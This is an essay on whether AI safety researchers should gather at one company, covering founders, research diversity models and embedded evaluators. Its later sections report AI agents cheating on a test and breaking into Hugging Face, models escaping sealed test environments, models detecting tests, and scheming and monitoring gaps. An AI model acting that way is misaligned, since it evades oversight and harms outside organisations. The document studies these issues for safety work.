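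*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who run MATS, argues that the field would have more founders if it respected them more. The author, who admits an obvious conflict of interest, thinks the whole field is held back because researchers and prolific writers get more status, better pay and easier access to senior advisers, so talented people who might have built organisations become researchers instead. Applications to MATS grew 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, while the number of working researchers grew by only 25 per cent a year. At that rate the field would be about six times its present size in eight years, short of the ten to a hundred times that the author wants.

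A commenter replied that the most prominent founders in AI safety had started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, which the commenter held responsible for much of the danger. The commenter also argued that if growth were the aim, people should join a large organisation, since these can absorb a lot of talent. The essay's author disagreed and named better examples, including Redwood Research, METR, GovAI and Apollo Research. The author knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sold training materials to AI companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The commenter expected many more such start-ups now that the business had become profitable.

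The two also disagreed about what founders need. The commenter thought the best organisations came from people who had worked out their own view of the problem and usually published it, or had at least spent a long time with a mentor who had. The essayist agreed that founders should test their ideas on others, but didn't think this required original research. Telling more beginners to become founders would achieve little if the commenter is right, and a few years in a strong group would be good preparation, but if the essayist is right, some people now in such groups could leave sooner.

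In either case researchers have to leave, which now can mean giving up more money. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Sutskever's company. DeepMind's restrictions on joining rivals also delay moves. Christiano and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI when it was much smaller, before offers like these. Anthropic may produce as many founders as OpenAI did, but its retention of recent recruits is no particular reason to expect that.

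### Depending on one host

FHI and the Superalignment team had little in common as research groups, but both depended on a larger organisation that could end their work for its own reasons. The faculty took four years to close FHI, which gave members time to find new jobs or start new institutes. The Superalignment team had a four-year plan but lasted less than a year. Its company had promised it computing power, but this did not protect the team because the company also decided how to fulfil the promise.

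Spreading researchers across several hosts reduces the chance that the field loses all of them, but not the number of posts it should expect to lose. If each host has a 5 per cent chance every year of shutting its safety group, a single organisation with all 100 of the field's researchers has a 40 per cent chance of losing them all over ten years. With four organisations of 25, the field should still expect to lose 40 posts on average, but the chance that all four groups close is under 3 per cent if the hosts decide independently.

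When one group closes, the surviving groups can also take in its people. When Superalignment ended, Leike could continue similar work at Anthropic because it already existed and had its own computers. GovAI had left Oxford before FHI closed. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI in 2020 to keep working with good colleagues, Leike would have had fewer places to go in 2024. Even someone who thinks researchers are most productive together has a reason to want a second strong employer.

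None of these cases has a proper comparison group, so they can't show how much research was lost or saved as a result. The closest comparison is between FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to start in 2012. The Centre had the same main subject as FHI and belonged to a similar university, and it was still open in 2025. That is some reason to think FHI closed more because of its relations with its host university than because of its subject. But this is only one comparison, and the two institutes also had different leaders and different amounts of money, so it isn't conclusive.

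Spreading researchers across several employers protects them less if those employers all depend on the same funder. Among the safety papers from the three machine learning conferences, 120 list Open Philanthropy as a funder, and only ten list the next most common philanthropic funder. So researchers at a dozen independent non-profits could still lose their jobs at the same time if one foundation changed its priorities.

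## Does a closely connected field explore fewer approaches?

If most AI safety researchers worked for one company, or depended on one foundation, they might all try the same few ideas. If those ideas failed, nobody would have made progress on the alternatives. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with simple mathematical models.

### Why some researchers should pursue the worse idea

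Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build toy models. Each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, because everyone agrees that they give an individual the better chance. But if only model-building can solve the problem, the group will never solve it.

In one version of the example, the chance that a method succeeds when *n* people use it is

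*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. The best number of people to put on X-rays is then

(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

where *N* is the total number of chemists, *p*₁ is the promise of X-rays and *p*₂ that of model-building. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *k* is 0.05.

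| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 72 | 28 | 81% |
| 57 | 43 | 83% |

The last row shows the best possible split, in which nearly half the chemists build models even though everyone considers that method half as promising as X-rays. This split is best because the hundredth person on X-rays adds almost nothing, while the first model-builder adds about 1.5 percentage points.

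Sometimes everyone should use the same method instead of splitting up. If *k* were a tenth as large, so that each person made much slower progress, all 100 chemists should use X-rays. The same is true if a method achieves little until the whole field works on it. Some safety experiments on large models may be like this.

The middle row is roughly where the chemists would end up if they cared only about winning a prize for the discovery. Some would leave the crowded method because they would face fewer rivals on the other one. Kitcher concluded that ambition can serve a field better than a pure wish to follow the best method. But this works only if people can get paid while they pursue an unpopular idea, and a junior safety researcher who needs a job from one of a few employers may not be able to.

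The chemists in Kitcher's example all choose X-rays because they agree about the evidence, whether or not they ever meet. Gathering researchers in one place would therefore lead a field to explore fewer approaches only if contact made them agree more, or sooner.

### How sharing results can mislead a group

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) showed how contact between researchers could lead a field to explore fewer approaches. In his example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, are considering a new treatment that may be better or worse than the established one. They put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works with the treatment they prefer, so only C and D test the new one. It is better, but both get discouraging results by bad luck. They would expect such a result 40 per cent of the time if the treatment were better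 and 60 per cent if it were worse.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability from evidence, each of these results multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After both results the odds are 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The other three are now even more doubtful, so all four choose the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake.

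If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have put the chance at about 0.56 and run another test. Two discouraging results in a row happen 16 per cent of the time, even though the new treatment is better.

Zollman then simulated larger groups of researchers. Each researcher starts with a random belief about the new treatment and uses whichever treatment seems better. The old one succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. After a round of 1,000 trials, researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose again. The simulation stops when everyone is using the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure the new one is better.

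In a *complete* network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a *cycle*, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours. With ten researchers, the group settles on the better treatment about 89 per cent of the time in the complete network and about 97 per cent in the cycle. A run of unlucky results reaches everybody at once in the complete network, but in the cycle people further round the ring keep testing, and their results can later change their neighbours' minds. Good results also spread slowly in the cycle, so the group takes much longer to reach the right answer.

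When Zollman tried every possible network of three to six people, those with more links were generally faster but less reliable. The most reliable networks were still connected, and four of the five best had just enough links to keep the group from splitting into separate parts. The result doesn't favour isolation, because researchers who never hear from each other can't correct each other.

In this model, researchers are linked to anyone whose results they see, whoever employs that person. Gathering people in one company would therefore add few links among researchers who already publish promptly, and more among those who do confidential work.

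### When the effect disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. In his version, the new treatment was better by only a tenth of a percentage point. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank when researchers ran more trials in each round.

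Larger groups also had less to gain from sparser connections. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of simulations and the cycle in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If each round were a three-month project, that would be five years compared with nearly 500, though the rounds don't correspond to any real length of time. When researchers need answers soon, a gain of less than one percentage point isn't worth such a long delay.

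In these simulations, limited communication helps when a small group has little evidence and the options are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety may fit that description. Nobody can yet test a method on a system far more capable than people, and only a handful of researchers may be working on a given question. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by letting people see less of it. They would prefer that researchers keep investigating both options and that fields require more data before dropping one.

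A related 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports them. Its simulated researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse, and when they do this often enough, the complete network does better than the cycle. Willingness to keep exploring can therefore matter more than the number of links. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that extreme starting beliefs, which make researchers stubborn, can preserve variety as limited communication does, but that a group with both may never agree.

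Real examples of the effect are hard to find. The usual one is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and many writers blame his study for persuading doctors that bacteria could not cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the major cause.

*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's paper. It concluded that doctors had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory, because other scientists had failed to repeat its early findings and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. Palmer's misleading result is therefore unlikely to have caused the theory's decline.

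### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments use real people instead of simulated researchers, and two of the best known produced opposite results. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) asked groups of 16 people to search an online map for oil. Participants could see where some of the others had drilled and how well they had done. Groups did better in efficient networks, where information reaches everyone in few steps, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a type of problem that was supposed to favour inefficient ones.

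*Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) compared fully connected groups with groups of the same size that were only partly connected. People in the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best, and soon they all had similar solutions. The partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that the fully connected groups never reached.

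The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the drilling task, anyone could copy a good site, so a group needed only one person to find it. In Derex and Boyd's task, people made the best products by combining what they had developed along separate paths, so a group that dropped one path early had nothing to combine later.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this research, Zollman (2025) concludes that variety helps on hard problems, such as those with many solutions that look good but are not the best, and makes little difference on easy ones. The review lists Mason and Watts's experiment among those where limited information can help, but that experiment's main result was the opposite. The studies may also disagree partly because people copied each other more readily in some than in others, since a dense network does little harm if its members keep trying new things.

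AI safety has problems of both kinds. A better test for whether a model is lying would be like a good drilling site, because every team could use it once one team had found it. Gathering researchers would help it spread. But a convincing case for trusting a very capable system may have to combine interpretability, monitoring and tests of behaviour. Gathering researchers could do harm if it led them to give up on one of these approaches before it was good enough to use. Both experiments were very short compared with a research career, so they are better evidence about which features of a problem matter than about how large the effect would be.

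### What happens in real fields

In *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large set of standardised experiments. Among claims examined in more than one paper, the experiments less often supported those from centralised communities. In these communities the same authors wrote many of the papers and used similar methods, so agreement between papers was weaker evidence than it would have been from separate groups.

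This is only a correlation, and it may arise because tightly connected groups study claims that are harder to confirm. It also concerns whether findings are right, not how many ideas people explore. But it is relevant to a company where every safety team uses the same models and code. A fault in a shared tool could produce the same wrong result in several projects, and staff might take the agreement as confirmation.

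*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how the subfields of star life scientists changed after the stars died. The stars' co-authors published less, as in the earlier study of sudden deaths, but people who had never worked with the star published more in the subfield. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while that person was alive.

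A star can therefore make close colleagues more productive and still discourage newcomers with different ideas. Measuring only the output of the star's own group would miss the effect on newcomers. The stars in this study had collaborators at many universities, so a field can have a dominant leader without a dominant employer. If one organisation employed most of the famous people, newcomers would probably be even more discouraged, because they would have to challenge the people they were asking for a job.

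### How insular is AI safety?

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many people in AI safety trained in the same programmes, depend on a small circle of funders with ties to effective altruism, and live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, sometimes with each other. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

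The article's main example of a crowded approach is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in it misguided and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers who agree with them. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to the approach ignore mainstream academic venues and rediscover existing methods.

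But popularity alone doesn't show that an approach has too many people. In Kitcher's example, 57 of the 100 chemists *should* use X-rays. Critics would have to show that the next researcher would do more good elsewhere. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Whether or not the decision was right, it didn't end the work at Anthropic or at universities, because DeepMind is a separate company.

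Shared beliefs may also affect how people read their results. The article quotes a paper about *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper warns that many of the studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI and may therefore read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It compares them to scientists who, fifty years ago, overestimated apes' ability to use language. This is a reason to have people with different expectations repeat the experiments, though it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

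Other evidence suggests more disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Some said the field's mistakes included insularity and a lack of independent thought. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought the field was more divided than an outsider might think. The interviewer had picked people partly for their range of opinions, which would tend to exaggerate the division.

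The field has also grown beyond the circle that Transformer describes. In the count of conference papers, most recent safety papers had no known link to the field's best-known organisations, programmes or funders. Their authors may have quite different assumptions, but researchers in the inner circle won't benefit from that if they never read the papers.

None of this shows whether companies and outside groups study different topics, which matters more here than whether they know each other. Sorting the same papers by both topic and employer could show this. Suppose one company puts 80 per cent of its staff on interpretability and 20 per cent on monitoring, while another of the same size does the reverse. Each looks narrow, but together they divide their effort equally between the two topics. If both put 80 per cent on interpretability, the second company adds people without adding variety.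 Counting papers would miss some of the companies' effect on research, because their researchers may avoid projects they expect the company's reviewers to block.

### Can one organisation fund rival approaches?

A company could gather researchers and still tell them to work on different things. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who sees the merits of every theory and decides who works on each. A research director with 100 staff could choose the best split of 57 and 43, which ambitious chemists would not reach if each chose their own work.

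A director can also give researchers an incentive to explore. Zollman's review describes exploration as a public good, since the person who tries an unlikely idea takes the risk while everybody learns from the result. People may therefore explore too little if left to themselves. An employer can pay someone to explore and promise that a well-run project won't harm their career if it fails. If an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, a director can move a whole team to it at once, whereas one person switching alone would achieve nothing. Kitcher makes the same point about laboratory heads whose students follow them to a new method.

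The director can misjudge the odds and still improve the group's chances. Suppose the director believes that model-building has a 2 per cent chance of success, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Using Kitcher's formula, the director would still assign 16 of the 100 chemists to it. The group's real chance of success would be about 76 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if everyone used X-rays.

That depends on a director who is willing to spend 16 salaries on an idea that looks almost hopeless. A director under pressure to show results could easily give it nothing, and a commercial company has an additional reason to prefer safety research that improves its products. Even a sincere promise may not last, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. A company that has hired 100 enthusiasts for one approach will also struggle to turn 40 of them into serious advocates of a rival approach.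 Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions can influence how scientists divide their efforts, but that moving them between methods is difficult, which makes planned training and recruitment important.

Having several employers gives a field some protection against one director's mistake, but only if the directors judge independently. Suppose each director has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing a good approach. If one company employs everyone, the field loses the approach 30 per cent of the time. With five companies whose directors decide independently, all five dismiss it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if all five directors adopt the same opinion half the time, perhaps from a shared funder or shared mentors, the field loses the approach about 15 per cent of the time, even with five companies.

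According to Transformer, the core of AI safety has much of this shared opinion. If so, moving 20 researchers from Anthropic to DeepMind might add little variety in approaches, unless DeepMind's managers wanted different work from them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." People can feel this way even in a field with dozens of employers.

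Funders may be better placed than employers to encourage a wider range of approaches. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares ways to keep researchers working on several approaches without preventing a field from agreeing once the evidence is good. Two of the more promising ways are having funding bodies coordinate who studies what and requiring industry to share its research. These would work well together in AI safety, because companies that shared more results would give everyone better evidence, and a foundation could pay some groups to continue with approaches that the evidence did not yet favour. But a foundation that pays for most of the independent groups has much the same power over who studies what as Kitcher's monarch.

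Employers could also hire more people from outside their own circle, but this takes longer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Hiring acquaintances saves each employer time, but when all employers do it, they choose from the same small group.

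## Does each AI company need safety researchers of its own?

Even if the field pursues every promising approach, one company may have too few people to put the results into practice. As kave argued in reply to Xu, how much that matters depends on how the parts of a company's safety work combine. Safety might be an O-ring process, in which every task has to succeed, or a Swiss-cheese process, in which harm occurs only if every layer of protection fails.

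### O-rings and Swiss cheese

The O-rings were seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because these ones failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Each worker has a skill *q*, the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of making the product worthless. If mistakes are independent, the expected value of a product that takes *n* tasks is proportional to

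*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

In this model two mediocre cooks can't replace a good one.

Because the skills multiply, good workers are worth most beside other good workers. Suppose a product takes two tasks, and there are two workers with a *q* of 0.9 and two with 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill yields 0.81 + 0.25, or 1.06 products, while mixed pairs yield 0.90. This is a reason to gather strong people even without a peer effect, such as learning from each other.

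Kremer notes that the result reverses when one worker backs up another, as a second pilot does. If a pair fails only when both members fail, mixed pairs yield 1.90 successes and matched pairs 1.74, because a strong worker prevents more failures when paired with someone who fails often.

The Swiss cheese model applies the idea of a backup to a whole organisation. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes James Reason's image of a system as a series of barriers, each with holes that open and close at random. A hazard causes harm only when the holes in all the barriers line up.

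### Two companies with four tasks each

Suppose two AI companies each have four safety tasks, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to behave, monitoring it in use and protecting it from theft. If most of the strong researchers work for one company, that company succeeds at each task 90 per cent of the time and the other succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the strong researchers are split evenly, both companies succeed at each task 70 per cent of the time.

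Under the O-ring process, the stronger company is safe with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Under the Swiss-cheese process, that probability rises to 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99 per cent.

| | Researchers gathered | Researchers spread |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring: expected number of safe companies | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| O-ring: chance that both are safe | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| O-ring: chance that at least one is safe | 68% | 42% |
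| Swiss cheese: expected number of safe companies | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Swiss cheese: chance that both are safe | 93.7% | 98.4% |

Under the O-ring process, gathering researchers together produces more safe companies on average but makes it less likely that both companies are safe. Under the Swiss-cheese process, spreading researchers out is better on both measures, and it cuts the expected number of unsafe companies from about 0.063 to 0.016. If one unsafe company could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the chance that both are safe matters most, and spreading researchers out raises that chance under both processes.

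A peer effect would have to be very large to change this. Under the O-ring process, the stronger company would need a 98 per cent success rate on every task for both companies to be as likely to be safe with gathering as without it. Under the Swiss-cheese process, no peer effect at the stronger company could be large enough, because the weaker company would still be unsafe 6.25 per cent of the time even if the stronger one became perfect.

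In the same example, where one more researcher would help most depends on the process. Suppose the researcher raises the success rate of a single task by ten percentage points. Under the O-ring process, that makes the stronger company 7.3 points more likely to be safe, but the weaker one only 1.25 points, because its other tasks will probably fail anyway. This may be why kave thought that someone who believes in the O-ring process should be less keen to work at any frontier company. Under the Swiss-cheese process, the researcher lowers the chance of harm by 1.25 points at the weaker company and by 0.01 points at the stronger one.

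If layers do back each other up, the most useful job may be at a company with few safety researchers rather than at Anthropic or DeepMind. According to an unconfirmed forum comment, xAI's whole safety team once had three people.

The example assumes that both companies are equally dangerous, whereas Xu suspected that DeepMind might build the most capable models. It also assumes that researchers who move add as much to one company's success rate as they take from the other's. If a strong team gains less from each extra person than a weak one, spreading researchers out would lift both companies' success rates above 70 per cent. At about 77 per cent, spreading would be better even for the expected number of safe companies under the O-ring process.

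The most doubtful assumption is that tasks fail independently. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason separated the active failures of front-line workers from latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed designs. One bad decision can open a hole in every layer. Suppose each company has a 5 per cent chance of rushing a release so badly that all four layers fail together. The expected number of unsafe companies under the Swiss-cheese process is then about 0.16 if researchers are gathered and 0.12 if they are spread out. Spreading them out still prevents almost as many failures as before, but that is now only a little over a quarter of the total instead of nearly three-quarters. Most of the remaining danger comes from managers' decisions to rush releases.

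Real safety work combines layers with O-ring processes. Alignment and control are layers, because researchers develop control in case alignment fails. But a monitoring system, which is one part of control, can itself be an O-ring process, because if even one server isn't connected to it, a model can run there undetected.

### Can a company rely on research done elsewhere?

Published research could make up for uneven staffing. Suppose the stronger company publishes the research that gathering produces, and this raises the weaker company's success rate from 50 to 65 per cent. Under the O-ring process, the chance that both companies are safe would then be about 12 per cent, twice the chance under spreading. Gathering would also be slightly better under the Swiss-cheese process. But researchers spread across two companies would publish too, so only the extra research that gathering makes possible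 should count towards this gain.

According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish in about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who comb through papers and blog posts. Reviewers are most likely to resist work that might frighten the public or help a competitor, which includes a good deal of safety research.

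Someone also has to apply a published method. A test for deception that works on Anthropic's models may need different prompts or a new threshold at another company, and somebody there has to notice when it stops working. These people need to understand the research and have access to the models, but they don't need to be famous researchers. So even if publication works well, each company needs enough safety staff to use what others discover.

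Outside organisations can do some of this work for several companies at once. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. This let one outside team compare all four companies.

### Can safety staff change a large company?

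Xu doubted that safety staff do good mainly through research, so his case depends partly on whether they can influence their colleagues. In a 2023 review of jobs at leading AI companies, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours thought that most employees would sway few specific decisions unless they were very senior, but that a good employee could become part of an organisation's "conscience". It added that criticism counts for more from someone who does the job well, and that staff who see something harmful can organise complaints, blow the whistle or resign.

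A company can also influence its safety researchers. Some experts warned 80,000 Hours that people absorb the views of those around them without hearing an argument they would endorse. A researcher who joins a company to make it more cautious might gradually come to value caution less. A larger safety team could protect its members from this by giving them colleagues who share their concerns. Measures of research output would not capture this benefit of gathering researchers together.

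In Xu's thread, the commenter who had given up on DeepMind's culture thought that people at both Anthropic and DeepMind lacked a gut sense that decision-making can be "fake". A company may hold meetings and write policies about a risk, then do what its commercial incentives favoured all along. He thought Anthropic could still fix this because enough of its leaders and staff were close to taking the risks seriously, whereas DeepMind was too large and complex. For him to consider Anthropic good enough, it would have to explain publicly why the problem is hard and plan, in some circumstances, to call for governments to shut down AI development worldwide for 20 years or more.

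Others in the discussion thought people underrated DeepMind. One pointed out that its governance team had written about international coordination while Anthropic had said very little about it, but wondered how much this mattered when Google controls DeepMind. In a separate discussion, someone claimed that most safety teams exist mainly to reassure the public. A participant who knew the companies called this very false of DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI, and thought a team's effect depended on how good it was at finding improvements that the rest of the company wouldn't resist. One such improvement is preventing a model from helping bioterrorists, since no company wants its product involved in an attack.

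This testimony comes from people with strong opinions, some of whom work at the companies. Still, it suggests that moving twenty researchers to a weaker company might achieve less than the example implies, because the example assumes that the company lets them do the four tasks properly. OpenAI had dissolved several of its safety-related groups, so even a large team could lose its company's support.

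### Is one very safe company enough?

The same critic of DeepMind wanted researchers to make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab", meaning a frontier company that could be trusted. He admitted he found it hard to explain why having at least one such company would be good for the world. In the O-ring example, gathering researchers raises the chance of at least one safe company from 42 to 68 per cent, which gives his view some support.

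Making one company safe is worth a lot if that company can protect people from the unsafe ones. It might develop defences against dangerous models, show governments that stricter rules are practical, or set a standard that competitors have to match. But if an unsafe company can cause a catastrophe regardless, this is worth much less.

Two incidents in 2026 cast doubt on whether any company is clearly above the threshold. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into the systems of outside organisations. Two incidents are too few to rank the companies, but one of them involved Anthropic, which has a reputation for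 a strong safety culture.

There is better evidence that one company can influence another. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. OpenAI might never have made this promise unprompted, but what it did next depended on its own managers and staff.

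### Access to models and computing power

Access to unreleased models and computers is a reason to gather researchers even if they don't make each other more productive. In Kremer's model, the best workers end up with the most equipment because they are less likely to waste it through mistakes. If AI companies do the same, the strongest safety team will get the most computing power, which makes the benefit of good colleagues even harder to measure.

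Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders need more access than they get by testing a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Some of the worst dangers, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, may arise while the company is still using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Apollo argues that final tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

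Access may matter even more as AI agents take on research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research and development. The review concerns AI research in general and doesn't show how well agents do alignment research, where mistakes can be harder to spot.

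People disagree about how far agents could take that work. Xu thought control would be easier for AI systems to automate than alignment. Wei Dai, a critic of his emphasis on control, replied that AI systems could help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, but that the philosophically confusing parts would remain a bottleneck. He added that people could not trust a misaligned system's answers to those parts. Another participant thought much useful work had no such bottleneck. On this view, people might need to check only a small share of the agents' output, and huge amounts of AI labour spent on ordinary experiments could cut the risk substantially.

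Whether access or headcount matters more depends on which of them is right. Suppose a safety team has 40 people who can each check 5 units of agents' work a year, or 200 in total. If the team has enough computing power for agents to produce 100 units, doubling it doubles the useful output, and hiring another checker adds nothing. If agents produce 400 units, half of their work goes unchecked, so more computing power adds nothing and each new researcher adds 5 units. Cheap AI labour could therefore make people with good judgement scarcer, especially if Wei Dai is right about how much of the work is hard to verify.

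During the period when computing power is what limits research, a small safety team with plenty of it could do as much as a large team with less. A capable team would then be cheaper for every company. But the company would have to give the team that computing power, and somebody inside would have to argue for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If outsiders can get the same access as employees, researchers no longer have to join a company to study its unreleased models. The pledges of September 2026 were an attempt to give outsiders this access. Amodei, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), asked evaluators in his version to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents and to help assess how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

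Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

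METR's review of the July models, published in November, shows that an outside group with access to confidential data can disagree with Anthropic in public. The disagreement was fairly mild, since both thought the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a profitable model.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses. METR will look for misbehaviour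 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its project needs. He hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger.

An earlier dispute made it more obvious that staff need protection when they talk to outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its policy on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is common, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever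 their contracts allow.

These arrangements also need staff. The six METR staff at Anthropic are about a fifth of the 31 people METR had in the 2025 tally. Placing six at each of the four companies in its pilot exercise would take 24, although METR may have grown since the tally. A METR representative wrote on a forum that companies' unwillingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. That could soon change if more companies grant access.

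### How independent do outsiders have to be?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

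Gyges thinks METR isn't independent enough either. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley that also hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't end its supervisors' access.

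Shared offices might give researchers many of the benefits of gathering, but a junior researcher who learns from Anthropic's staff over lunch there will also find it harder to judge Anthropic later. Gathering people at one company makes this problem worse, because the more of the field it employs, the fewer experts remain who have no friends or former colleagues there. Money can also make criticism harder. Some people in effective altruism worry that safety groups funded by Anthropic's newly rich staff will be less able to say that Anthropic needs restraining.

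Total separation would exclude too much expertise, though. Beth Barnes at METR and Geoffrey Irving at the UK's institute both came from AI companies, and people who have trained frontier models know where to look for problems. Rules against owning shares, together with a waiting period between working for a company and evaluating it, would remove the most serious conflicts of interest without excluding such people.

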